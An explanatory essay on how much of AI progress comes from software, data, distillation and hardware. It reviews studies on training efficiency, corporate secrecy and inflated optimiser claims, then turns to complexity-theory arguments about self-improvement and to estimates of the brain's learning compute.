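GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, came out almost six years apart. At Ho's preferred rate of tenfold a year, software would have become about a million times more efficient between them. He finds this hard to reconcile with their designs, which are not very different, and thinks much of the gain came from better training data.

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, makes the fullest case that most of the gain comes from better data. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba that does far better than Meta's Llama 2 of 2023 with a practically identical design. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from huge amounts of mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions written by other AI models. Millidge also points to the money AI companies spend on data. Scale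 AI and Surge AI, which pay people to write and label it, each had revenues of around $1 billion.

Millidge writes that he is relying on experience and presents no detailed evidence. Qwen3 also had a larger dataset than Llama 2, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. He proposed a simple test: training old and new designs on both old and new data, with the same amount of computation, to see which change helps more.

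Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one public model recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text, so they tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest compute budget, better data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

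When Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe and data directly with the 2025 recipe and data, they found a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains from design and data would give 44-fold. Patel and Han describe the two effects as mostly independent because adding them explained 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. But effects that add in benchmark scores don't necessarily multiply in computation. The experiment therefore supports a larger role for data than for design, but it doesn't establish a fixed share for each.

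The choice of benchmarks also matters. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, patents and computer code, did worse than models trained on an older collection of web pages. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so they may not have measured what models learned from patents or code. Patel and Han also expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text and would soon run out of the best text.

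Some of the gain that appears to come from better data comes from using data better. Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, with about a tenth as many tokens. But OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on many passes through a small dataset. Gundlach suspects that higher quality alone, with the amount of text held constant, would have given only a 2- to 4-fold saving. He finds the argument for better data more convincing on specialised tests, such as advanced mathematics.

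Different measures of performance may also explain part of the disagreement. Better data can greatly improve a model's benchmark scores but, as Byrnes argues, do little for its loss on a fixed piece of text. The 2024 study measured loss, so better data probably explains less of its 22,000-fold gain than of the faster rates that later studies found with benchmarks.

### What distillation saves

Distillation can produce especially large savings in training computation. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the model BERT and took only 3 percent as much computation to train. This saving of more than 30-fold leaves out the computation used to train BERT, which DistilBERT needed in order to exist. Distillation therefore reduces the computation needed to copy existing capabilities, but it doesn't necessarily make better ones possible with the same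 amount of computation.

Byrnes thinks distillation is also the main reason the cost of running a model of given quality falls about threefold a year. A commenter replied that distillation should produce a single gain when companies first adopt it, after which small models would improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes gave the example of one developer who distils an older model into a small one with 100 billion parameters, and another who distils a better model and gets the same benchmark scores with 40 billion. The second small model is cheaper to run, even though the method is the same. The commenter largely accepted this, but would still count some of the gain as algorithmic if the small model learns from synthetic reasoning.

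### Byrnes's breakdown and the replies

Byrnes sorts progress in language models into five kinds.

- Improvements to the core learning algorithm. Apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he guesses that these have saved less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year.
- Methods that let models handle much longer texts. He considers them very important but couldn't find a way to put a number on them.
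- Optimisations for particular hardware. They can save 20-fold if the first program is careless enough, but they have a ceiling, since no chip can be busy more than 100 percent of the time.
- Better data, including distillation.
- New abilities and ways of using models, such as step-by-step reasoning or working with images, which don't fit on a scale of efficiency.

Byrnes checked these guesses against nanochat, a small model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold saving over seven years. He suggests that hardware might account for a factor of 6, learning algorithms for 5, optimisations for 2.5 and data for 8. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so the match shows only that his account could be true. Many other sets of factors would fit equally well.

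The most detailed reply listed inventions that the Origin paper hadn't tested, including Muon, which the commenter credited with about a 2-fold saving. Gundlach responded that many of the important ones came after the first half of 2023, when the paper's coverage ends. Comments like this led Byrnes to raise his own estimate for the core algorithm from between 3- and 5-fold to about 10-fold. He wrote that he has no experience of training language models, so his numbers deserve less weight than his categories.

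The same commenter offered Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, as evidence of large gains without distillation or synthetic data. Gopher used about a tenth of the computation that two other laboratories' 2023 model families used to reach the same HellaSwag scores. Byrnes pointed out that DeepMind had trained Gopher on far more text from books. Better data could explain the difference, as could better settings or an unpublished method, and people outside DeepMind cannot tell which.

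Some respondents questioned whether data and algorithms can be separated. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned from games it played against itself, so its training data were new, but a better algorithm had produced them. Similarly, a collection of difficult mathematics problems is much more useful to a company that knows how to train a model by rewarding correct answers. In such cases, data and algorithms are two parts of one improvement, and there may be no good answer to which contributed more.

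### Dividing the credit between software and hardware

The same difficulty affects the split between software and hardware. Suppose a developer starts with an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP and ends with a Transformer trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the Transformer's gain is 6.3 at the smaller scale and 26 at the larger, the final model is as good as an LSTM trained with 780 times the original computation. The share of this improvement credited to software depends on whether the algorithm or the amount of computation changes first.

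| Order of changes | Credit to hardware | Credit to software |
|---|---|---|
| More computation, then the Transformer | 30-fold | 26-fold |
| The Transformer, then more computation | 124-fold | 6.3-fold |

Measured in doublings, software's share of the gain is 49 percent in the first row and 28 percent in the second. Neither order is more correct. Calculating effective compute avoids this dependence on order only when the efficiency gain is the same at every scale.

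Part of what researchers record as software progress therefore depended on bigger hardware budgets. Hanson similarly suggests that some algorithms become useful only once computers are large enough. Budgets also affect what researchers can discover. Byrnes thinks the Chinchilla correction took until 2022 partly because finding the error required training many large models, and partly because the error had done little harm until then.

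Growth in computation also depends on new algorithms. Patel and Han argue that many new model designs were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible, by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory. Measuring efficiency gains on a small model misses this benefit, which shows up as growth in computation instead. In another of Byrnes's examples, a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity that it uses drops from 60 to 40 percent until its engineers bring it back to 60. The engineers have made the system 1.5 times more efficient, but an outsider sees only that the company has more chips and uses them as fully as before.

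If scale-dependent gains do dominate, software progress would also slow if computing budgets stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) also counts such gains as weak evidence against extrapolating past progress. But scale can't be the whole explanation, because models had improved over the previous year with little growth in training computation, as Ho pointed out in his essay from early 2026. He thought the improvement probably came from better data.

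## Does the research record hide software progress or exaggerate it?

The research record probably both hides and exaggerates software progress. AI companies keep some of their methods secret, so any list of published methods leaves out part of the progress. But published methods often save less computation than their inventors claim.

### What companies no longer disclose

The most thorough regular survey of secrecy in AI is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in 2023. (Foundation models are large, general-purpose models such as GPT-4.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much computation its flagship model's final training run used. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Training data and training computation were among the topics companies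 disclosed least about, and outsiders need both to estimate an efficiency gain. The 2025 edition seems to be the latest, since Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (October 2026) still reported its results.

Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators for 2025, kept 9 unchanged and made several of the others stricter. Companies that prepared their own reports for the researchers also scored much higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company put into answering. Still, some companies became more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its flagship model with 6 × 10²³ FLOP. In 2025 it gave no figure, although it was still one of the three most open companies. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

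A company can also release a model without explaining how to make it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download their flagship models, but they averaged only 30 points in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The companies that disclose the most sell mainly to other businesses. On questions about how companies build their models, the index gives four such companies about five times as many points as the others, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

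Missing figures make estimates of software progress less certain, but they don't always make them too low. If a company's new model beats its old one and the company hides how much computation each used, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from software. Secrecy can also make software progress look greater than it is. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests it reports. A model trained on the test questions gets a higher score from the same computation, which looks like an efficiency gain in the statistics.

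### Late papers and unannounced methods

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) relays that researchers now needed several approvals and that some papers had to wait six months. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher on the papers that introduced the Transformer: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." All these accounts depend on one newspaper's interviews, so they are better evidence that the policy existed than of how much research it held back.

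A six-month publication delay by itself hides fairly little. If software improves threefold a year, a company's published methods lag behind its current ones by a factor of about 1.7, and if it improves tenfold, by a factor of 3.2. A constant delay doesn't affect the measured rate of progress, because last year's papers were equally late. The rate looks too low only while the delay is growing. If the delay grew from nothing to six months over one year, that year's papers would cover only six months of work, and a threefold improvement would look like a 1.7-fold one. Methods that a company never publishes could make a much larger difference.

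Google used one software improvement for more than a year before announcing it. AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had found a better rule for assigning work to the machines in Google's data centres. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the rule in May, it was recovering an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. That is an efficiency gain of a factor of about 1.007, roughly what Moore's law would deliver in a week. The gain is worth a lot to a company with as many machines as Google, but a study that counts the FLOP needed to train a model would not detect it, because the rule doesn't change how many operations any program needs. Google DeepMind chose this example to advertise AlphaEvolve, so we can infer little from it about how many other unannounced gains there are or how large they might be.

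Studies that compare whole released models, as most of Epoch AI's do, include gains from companies' secret methods, because those methods affect how well the models perform. Such studies miss a gain only if it hasn't reached a released model or if the tests don't measure it. Secrecy is a bigger problem for attempts to explain progress by adding up known inventions.

### Looking for a "secret sauce"

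If secret methods matter, some companies should get better results than others from the same amount of computation. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such differences among 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and fitted the formula

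ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + 0.789 × log₁₀(computation) + period + developer + model

Here y is the score after a correction for guessing, and the left side is its log-odds. The period term is the same for every model released around the same time and represents progress that all developers share. The developer term is the same for every model from one company, and the model term is whatever remains. Dividing any of these effects by 0.789 and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of computation. The period effect for the most recent models was 0.692, so shared progress raised scores as much as multiplying computation by 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5, would have.

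Mertens and colleagues attributed 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier to computation. They mainly compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30 percent, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85 percent. GPT-4.5 used an estimated 5,000 times as much computation.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
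| Computation | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

The parts add up to 2.6 because of rounding. The negative figure means that, relative to the other models from its own company, GPT-4.5 got less out of its computation than Llama 2 70B did.

The figure for GPT-4.5's computation is an outside estimate. If it were ten times too high, computation would contribute about 2.1 instead of 2.9, and the model term would be −0.5 instead of −1.3. Computation would still be the largest contributor, but we can't get a very precise percentage from two models when the computation for one of them is an estimate.

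Developers differed much more in how efficiently they built smaller models. The table converts the study's developer effects into computation, so a factor of 10 means a small developer would need ten times as much computation to get the same score.

| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 |
| Microsoft | 60 |
| 01.AI | 23 |
| xAI | 13 |
| OpenAI | 10 |
| Anthropic | 9 |
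| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7 |
| Google | 6 |
| Meta | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 |

The companies at the top of this table didn't make the most capable models. Mertens and colleagues found weak evidence that developers who concentrate on smaller models are more efficient. Distillation may be part of the reason, because the formula leaves out the computation used to train the larger model that the smaller one learns from. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. Even after the researchers allowed for developer and release date, the main developers' models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Much of the measured efficiency is therefore specific to individual models, and a company's secret methods evidently don't help all its models equally.

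OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are close together in the table, but they could still have many secrets if they all have the same ones. Suppose all three had found the same unpublished method, perhaps by hiring one another's researchers, and it made training ten times more efficient. A comparison among the three would show no difference. A comparison with small developers could reveal the advantage, but the estimates for these three companies are too imprecise to rule out that they have none.

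The study might also attribute some of that method's benefit to computation. The companies most likely to have such a secret also have the largest budgets, and with so few models from each company, the fit can't cleanly separate the two effects. It might also attribute to computation the gains that depend on scale, like the Transformer's growing lead over older designs. Mertens and colleagues did check whether extra computation had become more valuable over time. They estimated that its effect had grown by about 25 percent between the first and last periods, but the uncertainty was large enough that it may not have changed at all.

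The 7.5-fold figure for shared progress is also fragile. The effect for the middle period was 0.702, slightly higher than for the last one, so all the measured progress came between the first and middle periods. Applying the same conversion to the paper's results for major developers alone gives a factor of only 2.2, but it gives 51 for the larger half of those developers' models. The study also left out reasoning models, because nobody outside the companies knows how much computation these models use while answering. When the researchers added ten, progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on computation, though computation remained the largest factor.

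So the study is decent evidence that no leading developer owed its position before 2025 mainly to a method its rivals lacked. We can't use it to estimate how much progress came from methods that the leaders shared but outsiders didn't know.

### Speedups measured against weak baselines

A new method's speedup is measured against an old method, and a badly tuned old method makes the new one look good. Optimisers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters during training, are a well-documented case. AdamW has long been the standard optimiser for language models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten proposed replacements whose inventors claimed they were 1.4 to 3 times as fast. Eight of the ten claims were for exactly twice the speed. Yet developers of large models had mostly stayed with AdamW. Wen and colleagues name one notable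 exception, the Chinese model Kimi K2, which used a variant of the Muon optimiser.

Wen and colleagues then tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimiser, they changed one setting at a time and kept any change that clearly improved the result, until nothing helped. This required too much compute for the largest models, so they used the results from smaller models to predict good settings for them. To calculate each alternative's speedup, they worked out how much text AdamW would have needed to reach the same loss.

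No alternative optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank as models grew. With 1.2 billion parameters, Muon and another leading optimiser, Soap, were only about 1.1 times as fast, and Muon's average score on ordinary benchmarks was no better than AdamW's. Even 1.1 may overstate the gain, because speed was measured by the amount of training text needed rather than the amount of arithmetic. Optimisers of this type do extra work at each step. Good programming can keep that overhead below 10 percent, but an overhead close to 10 percent would cancel the gain.

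Earlier papers overstated the speedups from new optimisers mostly because many of them ran the baseline, AdamW, with settings from GPT-3, published in 2020. Wen and colleagues found that tuning just one of those settings, the learning rate, could make AdamW twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. That is as large as the speedup most of the new optimisers were supposed to provide.

Researchers can make this kind of mistake in good faith. The team that invented the optimiser Sophia did tune AdamW's learning rate, but their program hadn't fully shuffled the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW look much lower than normal. With properly shuffled data, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia on models below 0.5 billion parameters. Soap's inventors had tuned AdamW separately, and their claim of a 1.4-fold speedup was the closest to what the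 retest found.

Earlier studies had found the same problem. Wen and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Schmidt and others, which retested the optimisers of the time and found that unequal tuning could account for most of the claimed speedups. In 2023, Kaddour and others found that a properly tuned AdamW was still competitive for two older kinds of language model. Wen and colleagues concluded that fair tuning was still uncommon in optimiser research despite these warnings.

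Retests have problems too. Semenov and others tested optimisers at about the same time and ranked them differently, with two rivals ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues think this was largely because Semenov's group processed much less text between parameter updates, which suits some optimisers better than others. Wen and colleagues also trained no model larger than 1.2 billion parameters, so their prediction that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion is an extrapolation. Optimisers are also only one part of a training method, and improvements in data or model design may hold up better in a fair test.

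The results change the interpretation of some earlier evidence, such as the 2-fold saving that Byrnes's commenter credited to Muon. Muon first appeared in the NanoGPT speedrun, which uses a model close to the size at which Wen and colleagues found the largest advantage for new optimisers, so the saving may be smaller at other sizes.

### Failures that nobody publishes

Researchers are also more likely to write up ideas that work than ideas that don't, so chance makes published gains too large even if everyone tunes their baselines fairly. Suppose researchers test 100 new methods, none of which makes any difference. Random variation between training runs gives their measurements a typical error of 10 percent, and they publish only methods that seem at least 15 percent faster. On average, about seven will pass by luck, with an apparent speedup of around 19 percent each. Multiplying those seven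 speedups would give a factor of more than 3, when the true factor is 1.

These numbers are invented, and real researchers often repeat an experiment before publishing it. Companies don't release lists of their failed ideas, so it is hard to know how many there are for each published success. But there is some evidence that at least one company has suppressed unfavourable results, which is publication bias in the strict sense. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the Financial Times's sources described DeepMind holding back work in which Google's own models performed worse. DeepMind also reportedly held back research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so the overall effect on the record isn't obvious.

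DeepMind's policy therefore seems to have hidden progress by delaying papers on valuable methods, and to have made Google's models look better than they are by withholding poor results.

### Anthropic's 52-fold speedup

Companies sometimes publish very large figures from their own internal tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test the company runs on each new Claude model. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

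The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original program was, as with Wentworth's matrix multiplication. Someone could easily write a slower starting program and get an even larger number. The result therefore shouldn't be read as a 52-fold improvement in how Anthropic trains its models, as the company warns in a footnote.

The comparison between the two Claude models is more informative, because both started with the same task. It suggests that Claude became much better at optimising code within a year. But Anthropic took these measurements itself, and it sells the model it was testing. The human figure is also based on a few hours of work, so it doesn't show what an expert could achieve in a month.

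Anthropic's other figures mostly concern its employees' productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the real gain. Neither measures software progress, because writing more code doesn't necessarily make a model better or reduce the computation needed to train it. A figure for how much less computation Anthropic now needs to train a model of a given quality would be far more useful, but the article doesn't give one.

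### Why claimed gains can't be multiplied

Wen and colleagues list claims for ten optimisers, most of which are alternatives to one another, so a developer can't simply stack them. Multiplying the claimed improvements gives a factor of more than 1,000, but the best result in the retest was 1.4. People are more likely to multiply improvements to different parts of a training method, which can also give the wrong total.

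In an invented example, a company trains the same model in 2022 and 2026, and the second training run needs only one thirtieth of the computation. Four of the methods the company adopted come from published papers.

| Invented method | Claimed gain | Gain in a fair test |
|---|---|---|
| New optimiser | 2 | 1.2 |
| New training schedule | 2 | 1.1 |
| New model design | 3 | 2 |
| Better data selection | 2 | 1.5 |
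| All four multiplied | 24 | about 4 |

Suppose the four methods together give the company only a 3-fold gain, because the optimiser and the schedule partly fix the same problem. The remaining factor of 10 would then come from methods the company has never published.

An outsider who multiplied the published claims would get 24, which is close to the true total of 30, even though published research explains only a factor of 3. The estimate is close because the exaggeration in the claims happens to make up for most of the missing secret methods, which gave a factor of 10. If the secret methods had given a factor of 2 instead, the true total would be 6, and the same estimate would be four times too high. The outsider could not tell from the published papers which case applied.

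A better approach is to train the complete old system and the complete new one and compare them. Patel and Han did this with public methods and data, and the combined gain was well below the product of the gains measured separately. Only the companies could run the same comparison with their secret methods, and a company that found a large gain would have a commercial reason not to publish it.

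## How far are present algorithms from the best possible?

For some tasks, mathematicians can tell almost exactly how far present algorithms are from the best possible. One example is sorting a list with a program that can only compare two items at a time. Three items can be in six orders. Two comparisons have only four combinations of outcomes, too few to tell six orders apart, so some lists need a third comparison. With k comparisons, a program can distinguish at most 2^k orders. A list of 1,000 items has 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 possible orders, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 8,529.4. Any such program therefore needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. A proven minimum like this is called a lower bound.

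Merge sort, which dates from 1945, comes close to the minimum number of comparisons needed in the worst case. It splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges the halves by repeatedly comparing their front items and taking the smaller one. It sorts 1,000 items in at most 8,977 comparisons, and no method that sorts by comparing items can reduce that worst case by more than about 5 percent.

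Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training a neural network, is much less settled. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n tables takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 tables with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Larger tables can be treated as 2-by-2 tables of smaller tables, so the saving repeats at every level and the work grows as about n^2.807. Researchers have since lowered the exponent to about 2.37, most recently in small steps. A 2024 paper by Josh Alman and colleagues brought it from 2.371552 to 2.371339. The answer has n² entries, so the exponent can't go below 2, but nobody knows whether any method can reach 2.

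| Growth of the work | Steps for n = 1,000, ignoring constant factors | Multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook method, n³ | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| Strassen, n^2.807 | 264 million | 264 |
| Best known exponent, n^2.371 | 13 million | 13 |
| Proven minimum, n² | 1 million | 1 |

The matrix multiplication methods with the lowest exponents have such large constant factors that they would be no faster on any matrix a real computer could hold, so practical programs use the schoolbook method or something like Strassen's. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, the best possible algorithm could be several hundred times faster than these or barely faster at all.

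Even methods for small cases have turned out to be improvable. Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies two 4-by-4 tables with 7 × 7, or 49, multiplications. For tables of complex numbers, nobody improved on this for 56 years, until AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-writing system, found a method with 48 in 2025. Repeating the new method on 4,096-by-4,096 tables would take about 12 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's, though extra additions could cancel the gain. It is also unknown whether 48 is the minimum.

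### What P and NP say about the room left

In April 2011 the mathematician John Baez explained on his blog why he was working on environmental problems rather than the risks of AI. *What To Do*, a LessWrong thread about his post, turned into an argument over how much software could improve. One commenter, who doubted explosive self-improvement, thought that many scenarios of it assumed "massive software optimization" and that theoretical computer science made this unlikely.

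The sceptic's main reason was the widely held belief that P does not equal NP. P is the class of problems an algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the input size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that fast. In the travelling salesman problem, one of the hardest in NP, it is easy to check that a route visits every city and is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, but finding such a route may be very hard. If P does not equal NP, no algorithm can solve all large cases of the hardest NP problems in a reasonable time. The sceptic pointed out that such problems come up in designing chips and managing memory, which a machine would have to do to improve itself.

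The sceptic added that there are also limits to how well fast methods can approximate the best answer. In the set cover problem, for example, a planner might want the fewest radio masts that reach every town. A simple method repeatedly picks the mast that reaches the most uncovered towns. For 1,000 towns, it never needs more than about 7 times the fewest masts possible. If P does not equal NP, no fast method can guarantee a substantially better ratio as the problem grows. The sceptic noted that many approximation methods of this kind date from the 1970s, which suggests that researchers quickly got close to the best possible.

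Many everyday algorithms also seemed nearly optimal to the sceptic, such as those for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, multiplying large numbers, and computing determinants. For determinants, the best known exponent was slightly below 2.4 and the minimum was 2. But that small difference in exponents makes a large difference in work. At today's exponent of 2.37, the gap in work is 13-fold for a matrix with 1,000 rows and about 170-fold for one with a million.

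The belief that P does not equal NP is also compatible with enormous gains on hard problems. 3-SAT is a standard form of the problem that SAT solvers work on. Trying every assignment of n variables takes about 2^n steps, while the best known randomised method takes about 1.31^n. Both grow exponentially, but with 100 variables the better method needs over a billion billion times fewer steps. The time-leap experiment showed that SAT solvers have also improved greatly in practice.

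Another commenter thought the sceptic was looking at the wrong tasks. This commenter considered inductive inference, or learning from evidence to predict what comes next, the central problem of machine intelligence, and thought existing methods were nowhere near optimal at it. A third argued that researchers had close to optimal methods for some problems but were clearly far from optimal on others, since humans had many skills that no machine could match.

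The sceptic agreed that human thinking was far from optimal, citing common biases, but doubted that every improvement would help a machine improve itself. For instance, a program that recognised faces with fewer resources would be no better at designing algorithms. The sceptic also said that P not equalling NP made an intelligence explosion less likely but not impossible, and conceded that real cases of hard problems often have regularities that make them much easier.

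The reply about learning has held up better, since most of the gains in training efficiency described earlier came after 2011. Moving from LSTMs to Transformers reduced the training needed for a given loss without reducing the number of operations needed to multiply two matrices. A lower bound on that number does not limit how many matrix multiplications a learner needs.

### How to measure distance in learning

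In the Hutter Prize, contestants compress a large file of Wikipedia text. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space, so the size of the compressed file is a measure of learning. The commenter who emphasised learning estimated that a perfect compressor would do only about 25 percent better than the champion of the time, which seems at first to undercut the argument. Nobody can check this estimate directly, because no general procedure can find the shortest possible description of a file.

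Even if the figure was right, a small gap in file size can correspond to a huge gap in computation. In the formula that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues fitted to modern Transformers, the distance between a model's loss and the minimum is proportional to C^-0.093, where C is training computation. Halving that distance by adding computation alone would take about 1,700 times as much. A learning algorithm that halved it without extra computation would count as a 1,700-fold efficiency gain, although the loss might fall by only a few tenths.

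The commenter made a similar point about Go. By one estimate, a perfect player would rank at 11 dan, not much above the best humans at 9 dan. The commenter thought the gap looked small partly because of the board's size, and that bigger boards would reveal larger differences.

Later events suggest that the gap was bigger even on the ordinary board. DeepMind claimed that a later version of AlphaGo was three stones stronger than the one that beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, according to a reader of Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, an essay on the range of human intelligence. Professional ranks are generally less than a stone apart, so a three-stone lead would put the later version well above 11 dan. The lead over an earlier program may overstate the lead over people, but the later version also won all 60 of its games against professionals. Ke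 Jie, one of the world's best players, concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

### Worst cases and ordinary ones

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, replies to arguments like the sceptic's, mainly the writer Ramez Naam's argument that designing a mind probably gets much harder as the mind gets more intelligent. If the difficulty grows as the square of intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team. That mind would be about 70 percent as intelligent as the machine that designed it, so self-improvement would die out.

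Gwern points out that the machine could do better by copying itself, which would produce a mind at 100 percent of its level with little effort. Naam's second post describes a more sensible version, in which each additional unit of computation adds less intelligence. But this version assumes a fixed supply of computation, and Gwern thinks a capable machine would get more. That answer is about hardware, though, and doesn't show that the software could get much better.

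Gwern also argues that complexity theory mostly describes the worst case, and that ordinary cases can be much easier. Quicksort, another sorting method, picks an item, divides the rest into smaller and larger items, and sorts each group in the same way. If it always picks the smallest remaining item, sorting 1,000 items takes 499,500 comparisons. With random picks it averages about 11,000, which is still more than merge sort's maximum. Yet Quicksort is usually faster than merge sort on a real computer because it moves data around less, so choosing by worst-case comparisons alone would usually give the slower program.

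Lower bounds also depend on what a program may do. To sort 1,000 exam marks between 0 and 100, a program can count how many students got each mark and write the marks out in order. It never compares two marks, so the minimum of 8,530 comparisons doesn't apply. Timsort can also use fewer comparisons, by taking advantage of lists that are already partly in order. If the list is fully sorted, 999 comparisons are enough to confirm it.

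Approximation can help even more. According to Gwern, researchers have solved travelling salesman problems exactly for as many as 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they had found a route within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length by 2007. Despite the theoretical barrier, they evidently got almost everything a planner would want.

Even a vastly more intelligent planner could shorten that world tour by at most 0.0474 percent, though it might find the route with much less computation. Gwern argues that tiny improvements can still be valuable, since a shipping company that cut its last 1 or 2 percent of waste would gain a major advantage over its rivals. But a large payoff from a small improvement doesn't mean there is much efficiency left to gain.

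Gwern's chess example makes the same distinction clearer. Komodo, the top program in 2016, had an Elo rating of 3,358, while world champion Magnus Carlsen had peaked at 2,882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 percent per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Better play could hardly raise that figure, however far Komodo was from perfect chess.

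Constant factors matter too. Gwern says that careful programming and specialised chips can improve performance by several orders of magnitude, which lets a program handle inputs several times larger. This is true if the work grows slowly enough with input size. If it grows exponentially, even a large speedup adds only a few items to the input, and the sceptic's limit still applies to anyone who needs an exact answer in the worst case.

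Gwern concludes that complexity classes are too general for us to learn much from them about what AI could do. They don't show whether present software is near its limit. For learning, nobody has a lower bound nearly as informative as the one for sorting, so people who want a numerical estimate have mostly compared machines with the human brain.

### How much computation does a human use to learn?

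Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked how fast a computer would have to be to do what the brain does, given the right software. He thought that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at that speed a person's learning up to age 30 takes

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

Carlsmith's estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain mostly ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and he gave less than a 10 percent chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. This is among the largest published estimates for a single model.

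| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Learning to age 30 (FLOP) | Grok 4's training compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times as much |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 2,000 times less |

On the central figure, a person learns with 1/500 of the computation used to train Grok 4. On the high figure in the last row, the person uses more computation than Grok 4, so the conclusion that brains learn more efficiently depends on whether Carlsmith is right that such a high figure is unlikely.

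One objection is that hundreds of millions of years of evolution have already shaped a baby's brain, while a neural network starts training from random numbers. If the genome supplies knowledge that a machine has to learn, 10²⁴ FLOP leaves out some of the computation that produced human intelligence.

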